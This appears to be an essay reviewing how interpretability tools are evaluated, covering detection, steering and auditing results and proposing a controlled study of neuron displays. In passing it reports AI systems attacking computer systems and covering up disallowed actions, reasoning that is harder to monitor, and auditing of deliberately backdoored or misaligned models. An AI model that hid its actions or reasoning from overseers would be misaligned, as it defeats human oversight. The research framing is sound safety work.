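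The human evidence on language models comes from much smaller groups. Colin and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* as the nearest counterpart to their study. There, one author rated 162 learned features and neurons using examples from their whole activation range, and found the features far more interpretable than the neurons. One expert wrote the human descriptions that Choi and colleagues used for their main comparison, and one expert described the groups in the Texas circuit. In all three cases, people rated or wrote interpretations of a model's parts, but researchers didn't test whether the interpretations helped someone predict what the model would do.

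A second kind of experiment on image models comes closer to this. Colin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which participants predicted how an intervention, such as covering part of an image, would change a unit's activation. Synthetic images made to activate the unit could improve the predictions, but were little better than ordinary exemplars. The equivalent for text would be to ask analysts which word in a sentence to replace to stop a neuron from firing. This would test whether they know what causes the activation, since an analyst who has only noticed a common topic will often choose the wrong word.

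### Detection, steering and auditing

Researchers can test whether a method helps with a practical task instead of testing people's understanding. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved toward this approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team wants to solve problems directly on the path to safe advanced AI and to measure its progress with empirical feedback.

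Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people increasingly need to investigate specific incidents, such as AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and investigators must also explain the causes to the public.

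Lindsey's other main reason concerns the model's text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could gain more from looking inside a model when its text reveals less. This makes it more important to compare a neuron display with the text alone, though the display may not provide the missing information.

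Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks in the second part of their study, published in November 2026. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models based on what makes them fire (using top-activating passages and automated descriptions) and what they add to the output (using the J-lens). The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
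|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword search and similarity search | Neurons generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Neurons usually worse |
| Steering the model | Trained steering methods | About equal |

The detection results suggest that neurons are most useful early in an investigation, when an auditor worried about a new kind of harmful request may have no labelled examples of it. A neuron can help immediately, and can catch requests that avoid the obvious keywords. Once the auditor has labelled enough examples, a trained classifier will usually do better.

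To test auditing, Shone and Dunlap used models that researchers had trained to have known problems. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. Shone and Dunlap looked for the hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and the neurons helped an auditor find it.

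They also found that this extra training reuses functions that neurons already had, so published descriptions of the original model's neurons may still be informative about the altered model. But the approach requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Success on a model with a planted problem also doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a model without one. In a separate case study, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

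The steering result is limited evidence of what a neuron means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. An analyst who tested this vector at only one strength would have steered the model successfully towards one task but missed the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

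Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so the experiment shows that such vectors exist, not that neurons' output vectors commonly behave this way. Hewitt rejects the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, pointing out that they steer better than vectors found by averaging activations. Hewitt also advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations of what works. An analyst can apply this advice to a neuron by testing several strengths within the range it reaches in real text. If the neuron's effect changes from one strength to another, one label for that effect isn't enough.

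All these results concern whether neurons are useful, and they may depend little on human understanding. A Claude agent can read the exemplars for thousands of neurons, while a person with a prompt view may look at 50. Tigges and colleagues used a judge model rather than human readers to measure how well their descriptions predict firing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into a written explanation and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that explanation. AI agents with these explanations were better than agents without them at finding out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model.

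Even if agents do most of the auditing, displays for people are still useful because someone has to decide whether to believe the agent's conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards rebuilding the vector accurately and doesn't directly reward faithful or easily interpreted explanations. They therefore checked their findings on Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods. A human reviewer who can't tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one can't provide such a check, so what people learn from a display is still worth measuring.

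### Predicting behaviour with real and shuffled displays

In a direct test, analysts would study some of a model's answers and then predict its answers to new prompts. Researchers might choose eight behaviours, such as the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.8, verb agreement after a distracting noun, and assumptions about the gender of nurses and surgeons. For each behaviour, an analyst would study five prompts with the model's answers, then predict which of two answers the model gave to each of five new prompts. Each analyst would make 40 predictions in total.

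The researchers should choose the behaviours before they look at any displays, so that they can't favour those for which the neurons happen to suggest a convincing explanation. They should also select the new prompts so that the model answers half of them correctly. An analyst who always predicts a correct answer, or always predicts an error, will then score 50 per cent.

The analysts would be divided at random into three groups with the same amount of time.

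| Group | What its members see for the studied prompts |
|---|---|
| Real display | The prompt, the answer, and the listed neurons with their activations, exemplars and descriptions |
| Shuffled display | The same, except that each neuron has another neuron's exemplars and description |
| Text alone | The prompt and the answer |

No group should see a display for the new prompts. If the display listed a neuron that promotes "Austin", an analyst could predict that the model answered "Austin" without understanding how it produced that answer.

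The text-alone group is included because testingthewaters proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The shuffled group controls for other effects of having a display. People may look more carefully at a prompt when a program colours its words and lists 50 neurons beside it, and this could improve their predictions even if every description were wrong.

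When shuffling, the researchers should take replacement descriptions from neurons listed for unrelated prompts, in similar layers and with similar simulation scores, so that they look as convincing as the originals. If the researchers only exchanged descriptions among the neurons listed for one prompt, the same phrases would still be on the screen, and an analyst who saw "Bible verses" anywhere in the list for 9.11 would get the same hint as before. The exemplars have to move with the descriptions, or an attentive analyst will notice the mismatch.

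The main measure would be the percentage of correct predictions. If analysts typically score around 60 per cent on 40 predictions, chance alone would give equally skilled analysts' scores a standard deviation of about 8 points, and real differences in skill might raise it to 10. With 80 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two groups would then extend about 3 points either way. With five people per group, the number who took part in NeuronautLLM's usability tests, it would extend more than 12 points either way, and the study would detect only a very large benefit.

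The result should count in the display's favour only if the real display beats both the shuffled display and the text alone, with both confidence intervals entirely above zero. If its true advantage over each were 5 points, a study with groups of 80 would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of meeting this standard. The real display should also beat the text alone on at least seven of the eight behaviours, so that one easy case can't produce the whole result. If the display made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 4 per cent of the time.

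| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real display better than both others | The information about the neurons helps |
| Both displays equally good, and better than text alone | Having a display helps, but its descriptions and exemplars don't |
| Real display and text alone equally good, shuffled display worse | Analysts believe what they read, but correct information adds nothing to the text |
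| All three equal | The display doesn't help with this task |

Finding 240 interpretability experts would be difficult, so the researchers could run the study on computer science students after an hour of training, then repeat it with a smaller group of experts. They would need fewer experts if each one used all three versions on different behaviours. But an expert who noticed the false descriptions might then distrust the real ones, so separate groups are better where possible.

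Analysts should also give a probability with each prediction, because a display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. The researchers can score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, so a wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence gets a penalty of 0.81 and one given with 60 per cent confidence gets 0.36. If the group with the real display made as many mistakes as the text-alone group but was more confident in them, its average penalty would be higher, and an auditor would be better off without the display.
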